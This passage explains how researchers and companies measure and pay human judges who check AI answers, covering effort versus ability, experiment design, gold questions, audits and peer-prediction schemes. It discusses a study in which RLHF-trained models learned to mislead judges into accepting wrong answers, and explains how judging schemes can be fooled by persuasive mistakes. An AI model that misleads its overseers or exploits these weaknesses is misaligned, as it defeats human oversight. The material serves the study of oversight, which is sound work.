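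Apparent limits can also move with practice, so a single round of testing can underestimate what willing people are able to do. Pang, Parrish and colleagues, in *QuALITY* (2021), gave people 45 seconds to search a long story for the answer to a four-choice question, with a bonus of about 20 cents for each right answer. Accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. The researchers thought people had found better ways to search, though they also removed anyone who scored below 50% in a round, which would have raised the average even without learning. People got 83.8% of the easy catch questions right throughout, so most were trying.

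Supplying information has a different weakness. It can make checking quicker as well as making it possible, as the highlighted route did for people solving mazes. A judge who wouldn't spend ten minutes looking for a fact may still read it if that takes ten seconds. Her accuracy then rises even though she could have found the fact herself.

### Logs, experts and majority votes

A judge who can't tell good arguments from bad ones gains nothing by reading further, so a real limit on checking can itself cause low effort, as it does for Ruth. Researchers therefore can't tell from a log showing that a judge opened nothing whether more effort would have helped. To find out, they have to get the judge to spend longer and see whether the judgments improve.

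Logs are more useful for explaining successes. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations although GPT-3.5's direct answer had been wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the transcripts and found that in 20 of these, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer this time. In another 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what they learned. Most of the rest were accidents, such as participants choosing the opposite of the answer they intended. Counting all 72 as errors caught by checking would have overstated the participants' success.

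If experts do much better than other judges with the same pay, time and materials, the others probably lack skill. They might also lack interest, since experts may enjoy the questions more and need less effort to answer them. Non-experts' limits also vary widely. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, one of five participants scored 89% without help on reading questions, with five minutes for each question, while the other four averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues couldn't rule out cheating, but thought this person was an unusually good speed-reader.

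Majority voting reduces mistakes that judges make independently. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if a misleading question lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting does not remove errors caused by a shared limit on checking or by a shared shortcut, such as accepting whatever sounds confident.

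Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of four people, giving more weight to those who were more confident. Without AI help, this raised accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0% on exam questions, but only from 48.6% to 50.0% on timed reading questions. The small gain on reading could reflect a shared limit, since nobody had time to finish the story, or a shared shortcut, if all four searched for the same obvious keyword. The larger gain on exam questions doesn't show carelessness, because people know different things and a group can beat its members even when everyone tries hard.

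### Half an hour with the web

The best evidence for a real limit comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. Highly skilled people from outside each subject then tried them with unrestricted web access and a bonus for right answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these non-specialists spent over 30 minutes on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject got 65%.

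If the non-experts either worked out an answer or guessed among the four options, they worked out only about 12% of them:

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34

Lack of knowledge is a much simpler explanation for the result than low effort, especially as people with the right training did so much better. Some participants may have spent part of their half hour doing something else, but for low effort to explain the result, most would have had to waste most of the time and give up the bonus.

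This is a limit on answering hard questions, which isn't quite the same as a limit on checking answers to them. A judge who sees an AI's argument has specific claims to look up, and might catch an error even if she couldn't have answered the question herself. She might also find a wrong argument convincing. The questions were chosen to be too hard for non-experts, so the result doesn't show how often such questions come up in ordinary work.

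AI systems have since far outscored these people. The usual test for AI is GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. By June 2026 the best score was 94.1%, according to LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated". Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond, but those scores come from the full GPQA set. The experts who checked the Diamond questions scored 81.3%, and non-experts did badly partly because Rein and colleagues selected questions that most non-experts had got wrong.

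A non-expert who replaced a modern system's answers with her own would make the results far worse. To be useful as a judge, she needs a way to check answers that works better than solving the problem herself.

### Wrong answers that convinced people under time pressure

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people on judging a model's answers directly. The answers came from before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In practice, an automatic scoring system usually does the rating in their place.

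In the reading task, judges saw a question about a long story, two possible answers, the story itself, and an AI argument for one answer. They had three minutes, and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers trained the reading model with two scoring systems, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

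| | Reading, specific scoring | Reading, general scoring | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the answers, but judges accepted more of the wrong ones. With the specific scoring system, they did worse than a coin flip. Random clicking can't explain that, so the arguments must have influenced them, though perhaps only because they skimmed the argument instead of the story.

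Wen and colleagues checked whether judges had put less effort into the trained model's answers. On the reading task, judges used the full three minutes for both models, so their time couldn't show a difference in effort. On the programming task, however, judges spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the earlier model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's. So the rise in errors probably isn't due to a fall in effort. But this comparison doesn't show that judges worked as hard as they could on either model's answers.

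The time limits also restricted checking. Judges had three minutes for stories that take at least 15 minutes to read, so the reading task measured a limit on what they could check in that time. In programming, how judges tested may have mattered more than how long they took. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and Wen and colleagues designed the automatic score to imitate this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest official tests. In one example, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Learning to try large or unusual inputs might have helped that judge more than writing another simple test.

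The pay scheme for the programming task rewarded overconfidence. A right verdict earned $9 with full confidence and $4 with 75% confidence, "unsure" earned $2, and a wrong verdict earned $2 with 75% confidence and $1 with full confidence. If p is the chance of being right, full confidence earns 1 + 8p dollars on average and 75% confidence earns 2 + 2p, so full confidence pays better whenever p is above one in six. Even a judge who was purely guessing would have earned more on average by claiming to be certain. Yet judges mostly gave a rating of 75% to the additional wrong programs they accepted after training. They seem to have reported their doubts honestly instead of maximising their pay, which is some evidence against the idea that money was their only motive. Wen and colleagues warned, however, against reading the ratings as true probabilities.

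The judges had also been screened. After a practice round, the researchers kept 35 of 45 people for reading and 10 of 20 for programming. Those they dropped included some who agreed blindly with the AI, some who seemed to use ChatGPT and some who were very careless. Unscreened workers might have accepted even more wrong answers.

The main criticism concerns how the researchers trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found what they consider major bugs in the code. For the reading task, the training software cut each story to a small fraction of its length, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. The scoring system received none of the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn only to sound convincing. When they corrected these problems in one of the three experiments and switched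 to a newer model that could process whole stories, accuracy rose during training. They did not repeat the part with human judges.

The original researchers replied that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that withholding the story from the scoring system imitated people who don't have time to check a long text. They still regard the result as an example of a model learning to mislead without anyone intending it.

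The critics make a good case that the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces misleading models. Their objections matter less for human checking. Regardless of how the models became persuasive, screened people with money at stake accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers about the stories. It is still uncertain how many they would have accepted with half an hour instead of three minutes.

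### High scores without any checking

Low effort can also look like successful oversight. A judge who accepts every answer scores 75% if the AI is right 75% of the time, but 50% if it is right half the time. A score of 75% is therefore no better than accepting everything in the first case, but 25 percentage points better in the second.

Let q be the share of AI answers that are right, s the share of right answers the judge accepts, and d the share of wrong answers she rejects. Her accuracy is

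q × s + (1 − q) × d

A judge who accepts every answer without checking scores q, the share of answers that are right. A judge who checks scores higher only if she catches more wrong answers than she rejects right ones. That requires (1 − q) × d to be greater than q × (1 − s), where d is the share of wrong answers she catches and s is the share of right answers she accepts. If she catches 60% of the wrong answers, she must reject fewer than 20% of the right ones when q is 75%, and fewer than 4% when q is 94%. As AI improves, even a competent judge may therefore score below one who accepts everything.

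One remedy is to average s and d, so that a judge who always accepts scores 50% whatever q is. Another, used in several debate studies, is to choose questions so that the AI is wrong half the time. The baseline is then easy to beat, but judges may become more suspicious than they would be of an AI that is usually right.

People who try to check an answer can still score near the baseline. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* did about as well as if they had accepted every answer, even though they had researched each question online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others found no contradicting evidence and took that as confirmation. The questions were about surgery, law and an invented language, and many of the freelancers didn't know what a contradiction would look like.

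Bowman and colleagues got a much better result, with people and AI together beating either one alone by a wide margin. Participants chatted with an AI assistant and then answered four-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about long stories and had a five-minute limit. Participants earned at least $20 an hour with no bonus for accuracy, and saw the right answer after each question.

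In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain on the exam questions may have come from a simple rule: answer if you know, and otherwise accept what the AI says. A rough calculation shows that this could work. People alone scored 57.2%. If they either knew an answer or guessed among four options, they knew about 43% of the answers. The AI also scored 57.2%. If people accepted its answer on the 57% of questions they didn't know, they would score

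0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Predicted if people answer when they know and otherwise defer | 75.6% | 72.0% |

The match on exam questions is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people can always tell when they know the answer, and that the AI is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the ones they do. If the AI got only half of the questions they don't know right, the prediction would fall to 71.5%. Still, people could have got most of the benefit without judging any arguments.

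Recchia and colleagues based their suggestion on the transcripts. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. The pattern isn't proof, since people probably ask more about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often even if asking helped. Participants also reported useful strategies, such as asking about each option separately.

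The researchers found no such pattern for the reading questions. They argue that the rule would have been of little use there because people hadn't had time to read the story. The calculation suggests that deferring could still have helped, but people scored about five points higher than it predicts. Some of them did check, by asking the AI for quotations and looking for them in the story.

A judge can sensibly aim for a high score by answering the questions she knows and deferring to the AI on the rest, but this is poor oversight. Suppose the AI improves until it is right 95% of the time on every kind of question. She would then score 97%, but she would catch errors only on the 43% of questions she could have answered herself, and would accept every other mistake.

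### Is ordinary effort part of the limit?

One could object to treating low effort as a flaw in the experiment, since real overseers get tired and bored too. If a company plans to pay people 40 cents a verdict, the accuracy they reach for 40 cents matters far more than the accuracy they could reach. As Wen and colleagues point out, companies often train and rate models with feedback from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each answer. A model trained this way can learn from whatever those users overlook, whether or not they would have noticed it with more care.

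Some lapses are also hard to prevent with higher pay. Suppose Omar is right 85% of the time on his first ten questions but only 70% of the time by his fiftieth, however much he earns. His limit over a full day's work is lower than it appears in a short experiment. Any claim about a capacity limit should therefore specify the workload as well as the task and tools.

Low effort and lack of ability need different remedies. Better pay, shorter shifts or a required written reason might help a judge who isn't trying, but not one who lacks the ability to check the answer. If a study counts both as "human error", readers can't tell which remedy is needed.

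The pay in an experiment may also differ greatly from the pay in the job that the experiment is meant to represent. Somebody who decides whether a powerful AI system is safe to release may have weeks, a high salary and a reputation to protect. If online workers miss an error in one minute, this person might still catch it. Results from generously paid, hand-picked judges are also weak evidence about routine ratings.

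Ordinary effort is therefore the right thing to measure for predicting what a model will learn from cheap feedback, but failures under ordinary effort don't establish that people cannot check something. An experiment can provide evidence on both questions if it tests people under ordinary conditions and much better ones.

### An experiment that varies pay, time and information

Suppose 200 people without training in chemistry each judge 16 AI answers to chemistry questions, half of them wrong. The experiment varies three things:

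- **Pay:** Everyone earns $15 an hour. Half the judges, chosen at random, also earn $3 for each right verdict. Each judge hears about only one scheme, because people judge payments by comparison.
- **Time:** Each question stays on the screen for either one minute or six, and the judge can't move on sooner.
- **Information:** Each question comes with either a textbook page explaining the principle needed to find the mistake, or an equally long page on a related topic. Neither page mentions the question.

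Each judge answers four questions under each combination of time and page, with questions randomly assigned to combinations separately for each judge. Sessions last 56 minutes, not counting instructions. If judges with the bonus are right 70% of the time, total pay is about $6,200 before platform fees.

The next table gives invented results for five of the eight conditions, depending on what is holding the judges back.

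| Pay, time and page | Low effort | Missing information | Both | Lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay, 1 minute, related page | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Ordinary pay, 6 minutes, related page | 63% | 63% | 62% | 62% |
| Bonus, 6 minutes, related page | 80% | 64% | 63% | 62% |
| Ordinary pay, 6 minutes, useful page | 65% | 80% | 64% | 62% |
| Bonus, 6 minutes, useful page | 84% | 82% | 82% | 63% |

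The "Both" column shows why it helps to vary everything in one experiment. A study that only raised the bonus would find almost no effect because the judges would still lack the fact they need, and one that only supplied the useful page would find almost none because they wouldn't read it carefully. Researchers running either study could wrongly conclude that the judges had reached a limit.

With 1,600 verdicts under each pay scheme, the experiment could estimate the average effect of the bonus to within about three percentage points either way, or somewhat less precisely if some judges are much better than others. The pattern in the "Both" column is harder to detect. It depends on how much more the bonus helps with the useful page than without it when judges have six minutes, and the estimate of that difference would be uncertain by at least nine points either way. The experiment would detect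 the invented difference of 17 points but would probably miss a difference of five.

The judges should work in a supervised room, because a $3 bonus also gives them a reason to ask a chatbot for help. When they reject an answer, they should name the step they think is wrong, so that researchers can tell a caught mistake from a lucky guess. The questions should come in random order so that researchers can compare the first four with the last four for signs of fatigue. Measuring accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers would show whether the bonus had only made judges more suspicious.

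A few chemists should judge the same answers with the same pages and times. If the non-chemists stay near 62% in every condition while the chemists score 85%, the next experiment should teach some of the non-chemists the relevant chemistry before they start.

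## How can judges be paid to take care when nobody knows the right answer?

Researchers can offer $3 for each right verdict on a chemistry question because they have an answer key. A company that wants people to check an AI's new proof, or its advice on an unusual legal case, usually has no key. If judges score 80% with an accuracy bonus and 63% without one, the 80% reflects their ability, but it may be a poor guide to how well they would judge for a company that can't offer the bonus because it has no key. There are several substitutes for an accuracy bonus, but each rewards something slightly different from being right.

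### Hidden gold questions

The company can mix gold questions, which have known answers, in with the rest and pay the bonus only on those. If a judge can't tell which items are gold, every item might be one. Let g be the share of items that are gold. The earlier condition for care to pay becomes

g × b × Δa > w × Δt

Mina needed a bonus of $4.00 per right verdict to work carefully instead of skimming. If only one item in ten is gold, meaning the company already knows the answer, she needs $40 for each gold item she gets right. On 40 items, a careful Mina would earn an average bonus of $128 either way, so using gold items means the company needs to know fewer answers, but it doesn't save money. It also makes her earnings depend more on luck.

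| Share of items that are gold | Bonus per right gold item | Standard deviation of her total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4 | $10 |
| 25% | $16 | $20 |
| 10% | $40 | $32 |
| 5% | $80 | $45 |

With only two gold items in 40, one careful judge in 25 would get both wrong and earn no bonus. Smaller bonuses are enough when judges are paid by the hour. At $9 an hour, Mina needed only $1.00 per right verdict, or $10 per gold item if a tenth of the items are gold.

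These figures assume that the gold items are as hard as the real ones. Suppose they are easier, so that Mina gets 90% of them right by skimming and 95% by working carefully. Working carefully now raises her accuracy by five percentage points instead of 15, so the bonus has to triple to $120 per gold item. If she can recognise the gold items, no bonus is big enough to make her work carefully on the real ones, because she can take care on the gold items and guess on the rest.

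Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold questions whose answers are certain and which look like ordinary items. They asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer AI response in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold pairs right. Half the participants saw gold pairs that looked like the others, while the rest saw the same pairs with an instruction to pick a particular response.

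Among people with disguised gold questions, those who passed got 92.2% of the ordinary pairs right and those who failed got 81.1%. Among people with the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was wider with the disguised questions, so they may be better at identifying careful workers, but with 45 people in each group this could easily be chance. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

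The two recommendations are also hard to follow together. Liu, Cai and colleagues chose the pairs that an automatic scoring system rated with the most confidence, and those are probably among the easiest. In oversight, the items whose answers are certain tend to be those that people can already check. Researchers could make harder gold items by planting subtle mistakes in correct answers, though judges might learn to spot planted mistakes without getting better at finding the AI's own.

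Adding gold questions helps less than one might expect when the bonus depends on passing a threshold, because a judge comfortably above it can ease off until she is only just above it. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that if the company adjusts the threshold to keep her effort at the level it wants, her chance of narrowly missing the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 100 to 400 gold questions would cut that chance by a little over half.

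### Expert audits after the fact

If nobody can prepare gold questions in advance, an expert can check a random sample of verdicts later. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this for students who grade each other's essays, with teaching assistants as the trusted checkers. As with gold questions, graders in the model gain by taking care when the chance of being checked, multiplied by the extra reward that care earns in a check, outweighs the effort.

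Experts make mistakes too. If the expert is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to Mina's, a 15-point gain in Mina's accuracy raises her agreement with the expert by only 12 points. Mina then needs $50 per audited verdict instead of $40. She also has to wait for the money and trust that it will come. Workers in the face-labelling experiment did worse when part of their pay came afterwards and depended on their results.

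Motivating a judge takes far fewer audits than measuring her accuracy. Auditing even one item in 40 gives Mina a reason to be careful if the reward is large enough. But an expert would have to check around 90 verdicts to tell a judge who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 65% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

The number of expert checks needed can be much higher when people compare AI responses by preference, because careful people often disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an expert would need to check 100 to 500 comparisons per worker on three of the four datasets it examined. If a worker makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the company might as well hire the expert to make them instead, but it would still need a way to assess the expert.

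One proposal is to show workers some items twice and reward them for giving the same answer both times. This needs no expert, and it catches people who click at random, which is how the proposal models low effort. It would be a bad way to pay judges of AI answers, because someone who clicks "accept" every time would earn the full reward.

### Paying judges to agree

A company with neither gold questions nor experts can still pay each judge according to how her report compares with her peers' reports. Schemes that do this are called peer prediction. In the simplest version, two judges see the same answer and both get a bonus if their verdicts match.

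Suppose Mina and a partner with the same abilities each earn $8 when they agree, and half the AI's answers are right. If both work carefully, each is right 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items if their mistakes are independent. The table shows Mina's average earnings per item after subtracting the value of her time at $12 an hour.

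| What Mina does | Partner works carefully | Partner always says "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | $4.64 | $3.20 |
| Skims | $4.52 | $3.80 |
| Always says "correct" | $3.98 | $7.98 |

Mina does best by doing what her partner does, whether that is being careful or always saying "correct". Both situations are equilibria, meaning that neither judge can gain by changing her behaviour alone, but each earns over $3 more per item when they both always say "correct".

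The problem gets worse as the AI gets more accurate. If 90% of the AI's answers are right, a careful partner says "correct" 74% of the time. Mina would match her on 74% of items by always saying "correct", but on only 68% by checking, so Mina would earn more by accepting every answer even when her partner checks carefully.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to remove the reward for blind agreement. It requires each judge to work on several items. In its simplest form, the calculation has three steps:

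1. Give Mina one point if she and her partner agree on the same item.
2. Take one of Mina's verdicts on another item and one of her partner's verdicts on a third item. Subtract a point if those two verdicts match.
3. Multiply the result by a fixed sum of money.

If both judges always say "correct", they agree on every shared item and on every pair of different items, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. If both flip coins, they agree half the time in each comparison and average zero. If both are careful and half the AI's answers are right, they agree on 68% of shared items but only 50% of pairs of different items, so each averages 0.18.

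When both judges have accuracy a and a share q of the AI's answers is right, the average score is

2 × (2a − 1)² × q × (1 − q)

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest judging is an equilibrium under their payment scheme and that no other equilibrium pays judges more. This holds even if judges differ in ability and can use a different strategy for each item. If each item also has some chance of going to a trusted judge who tries hard and reports honestly, careful judging becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

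The scheme gets riskier for judges as the AI improves. To make careful work more worthwhile than skimming, Mina needs about $6.67 per point when half the answers are right and $18.52 per point when 90% are. She averages $1.20 per item at either rate, but at the higher rate a single unlucky item can cost her $18.52. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that adding one point to every score would prevent negative payments, but at the higher rate this would add $18.52 to the cost of every verdict.

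Gao and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that judges can agree by using cues they can spot with little effort and that vary from item to item, such as an essay's length or spelling mistakes. Suppose half the AI answers cite a source, and Mina and her partner accept those and reject the rest. They agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated pairs, so each scores 0.50 on average, nearly three times what they would get by reading carefully.

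Two judges can rely on the same obvious cue without conspiring, because it may occur to both of them. Gao and colleagues prove that if payments depend only on the judges' reports, and the designer doesn't know beforehand how the useful and useless signals are distributed, no payment scheme can guarantee that honest, careful judging pays best.

Dasgupta and Ghosh favored paying judges by agreement partly because they considered random checks too wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of using a small budget for expert audits. One pays by agreement on the unaudited items, while the other pays a fixed amount for them. For every agreement scheme they knew of, paying by agreement required at least as many audits as the fixed payment. When everyone else is following an easy cue, agreement pay gives Mina a reason to follow it too, so the audits have to outweigh that incentive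 as well as her wish to save time.

But they assumed that rewards cost the organiser nothing, which is roughly true when the rewards are course grades. A company paying cash can't raise the reward as freely to make up for rare audits.

### Asking judges to predict each other

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each judge for her own verdict and for an estimate of how many others will give each verdict. A verdict earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of judges say an answer is wrong, but the average prediction (a geometric mean) was 25%. Those who said "wrong" score ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, while those who said "correct" score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

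The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes an answer is wrong will usually give a higher estimate of how many people share that belief than someone who believes the answer is correct. She should therefore expect her own view to be the one whose popularity others underestimate, so she does best by reporting it.

Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the original method needs a very large number of judges for each item. That would make it expensive to use for checking AI answers. A later version works with small groups, but judges can earn the maximum payment by all giving the same report without looking at the item.

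Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found that the method made people more honest in large online surveys where the honest distribution of answers was known. But an oversight study also needs judges to take care, and a judge can skim and still report her opinion honestly.

Some evidence suggests that thinking about other people's answers also improves accuracy. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared social incentives, financial incentives and mixtures of the two on Mechanical Turk. Workers gave more accurate answers than a control group when they had to consider how their peers would respond and money was at stake. Most of the other schemes had little effect, perhaps because, as Ho and colleagues suggested, the bonus was too small. Workers in India and those with weaker web skills did worse under every scheme.

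Perhaps predicting other people's answers made workers consider the question from more than one side, or perhaps they cared more about money that depended on their peers. Either way, they didn't settle on a lazy shared answer, though in theory they could have. Gao and colleagues call the wider evidence mixed, citing three experiments, including this one, in which people reported truthfully, and another in which participants colluded on uninformative answers.

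### Jurors who earn more by joining the majority

Some online services already pay people for agreeing with each other. Kleros, which settles disputes between users of blockchain systems, rewards jurors who vote with the majority and penalises those who don't. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2023) analyses when payments like these lead to correct verdicts if jurors care only about money and effort.

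In the model, a juror who makes no effort has a 50% chance of forming the right opinion. Effort raises that chance for well-informed jurors (to 1 − e^(−x)/2 after effort x, in the main example) and lowers it for misinformed jurors (to e^(−x)/2). Jurors don't know which type they are, but they can compare their opinions with past verdicts. Each then decides how hard to work and whether to vote with or against her own opinion.

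Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that nobody making any effort is an equilibrium, whatever the payments. They also prove that every equilibrium in which the majority is probably right has a mirror image in which the majority is equally likely to be wrong. To see which outcome would emerge, they simulated 100 jurors over 50 rounds. All the jurors began by making some effort and voting honestly, then adjusted their behaviour to earn as much as possible.

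The verdicts were mostly random when the jurors' reward for being in the majority was below about 2.5 units, where one unit just makes up for one unit of effort. Above that level, the verdicts stayed random unless the jurors tried hard enough in the first round. If they did, the majority was usually right when enough jurors were well-informed and usually wrong when most were misinformed.

In this model, individual jurors don't need to be very accurate for the majority to be right. A well-informed juror facing a clear majority and a reward of 3 would work until she was right 67% of the time, and a reward of 5 would raise that to 80%. The majority of 100 such jurors is almost always right. Misinformed jurors could help too. Those who saw that their opinions usually conflicted with past verdicts would vote against their own opinion, though real judges seem unlikely to do that.

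Caragiannis and Schwartzbach are optimistic because they think real jurors are, on average, closer to well-informed than misinformed. That assumption is plausible for a dispute over a late delivery but less safe for AI answers, because an AI that has learned to persuade people can make an ordinary judge misinformed, so that she moves further from the truth as she reads more.

### When a wrong answer convinces almost everyone

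Suppose 90% of judges accept a persuasive wrong answer, but Mina finds the flaw. If she earns an $8 bonus for agreeing with one other judge, she has a 90% chance of earning it by accepting the answer and a 10% chance by rejecting it. Rejecting it therefore costs her $6.40 on average, so if she expects other judges to miss the flaw, she has a financial incentive not to report it.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction helps in milder cases. It rewards Mina for rejecting an answer if her partner is more likely to reject that answer than a typical one. If half the answers are right, and judges accept 90% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, then her partner rejects 22.5% of all answers but 35% of wrong ones, so rejecting a wrong answer pays even though most judges accept it.

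The correction fails when wrong answers are more convincing than right ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that judges who make a full effort are right at least half the time. But in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers from one trained model and gave wrong verdicts 58.5% of the time overall. If at least about 22% of that model's answers were right, judges accepted a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. The corrected scheme would then, on average, have paid a judge for accepting a wrong answer.

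The Bayesian truth serum could still reward a minority who notice the flaw, as long as the minority is larger than the judges predict. If 10% of judges reject the answer and the judges predicted, on average, that 4% would, rejecting it pays well. If nobody notices the flaw, the judges' reports contain no trace of it, so no way of scoring those reports can reward finding it.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that peer prediction resisted deception when used to evaluate language models, but this result doesn't show how paid people would respond to peer prediction.

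Scoring judges on gold questions doesn't depend on what other judges believe. A company could collect persuasive wrong answers in subjects where it has an answer key, hide them among the real items, and pay judges well for rejecting them. Judges would then have a reason to trust their own checking over the likely majority view. They would still need enough knowledge to find the flaw, and a judge who learns to catch persuasive mistakes in school chemistry may not catch them in a new proof.
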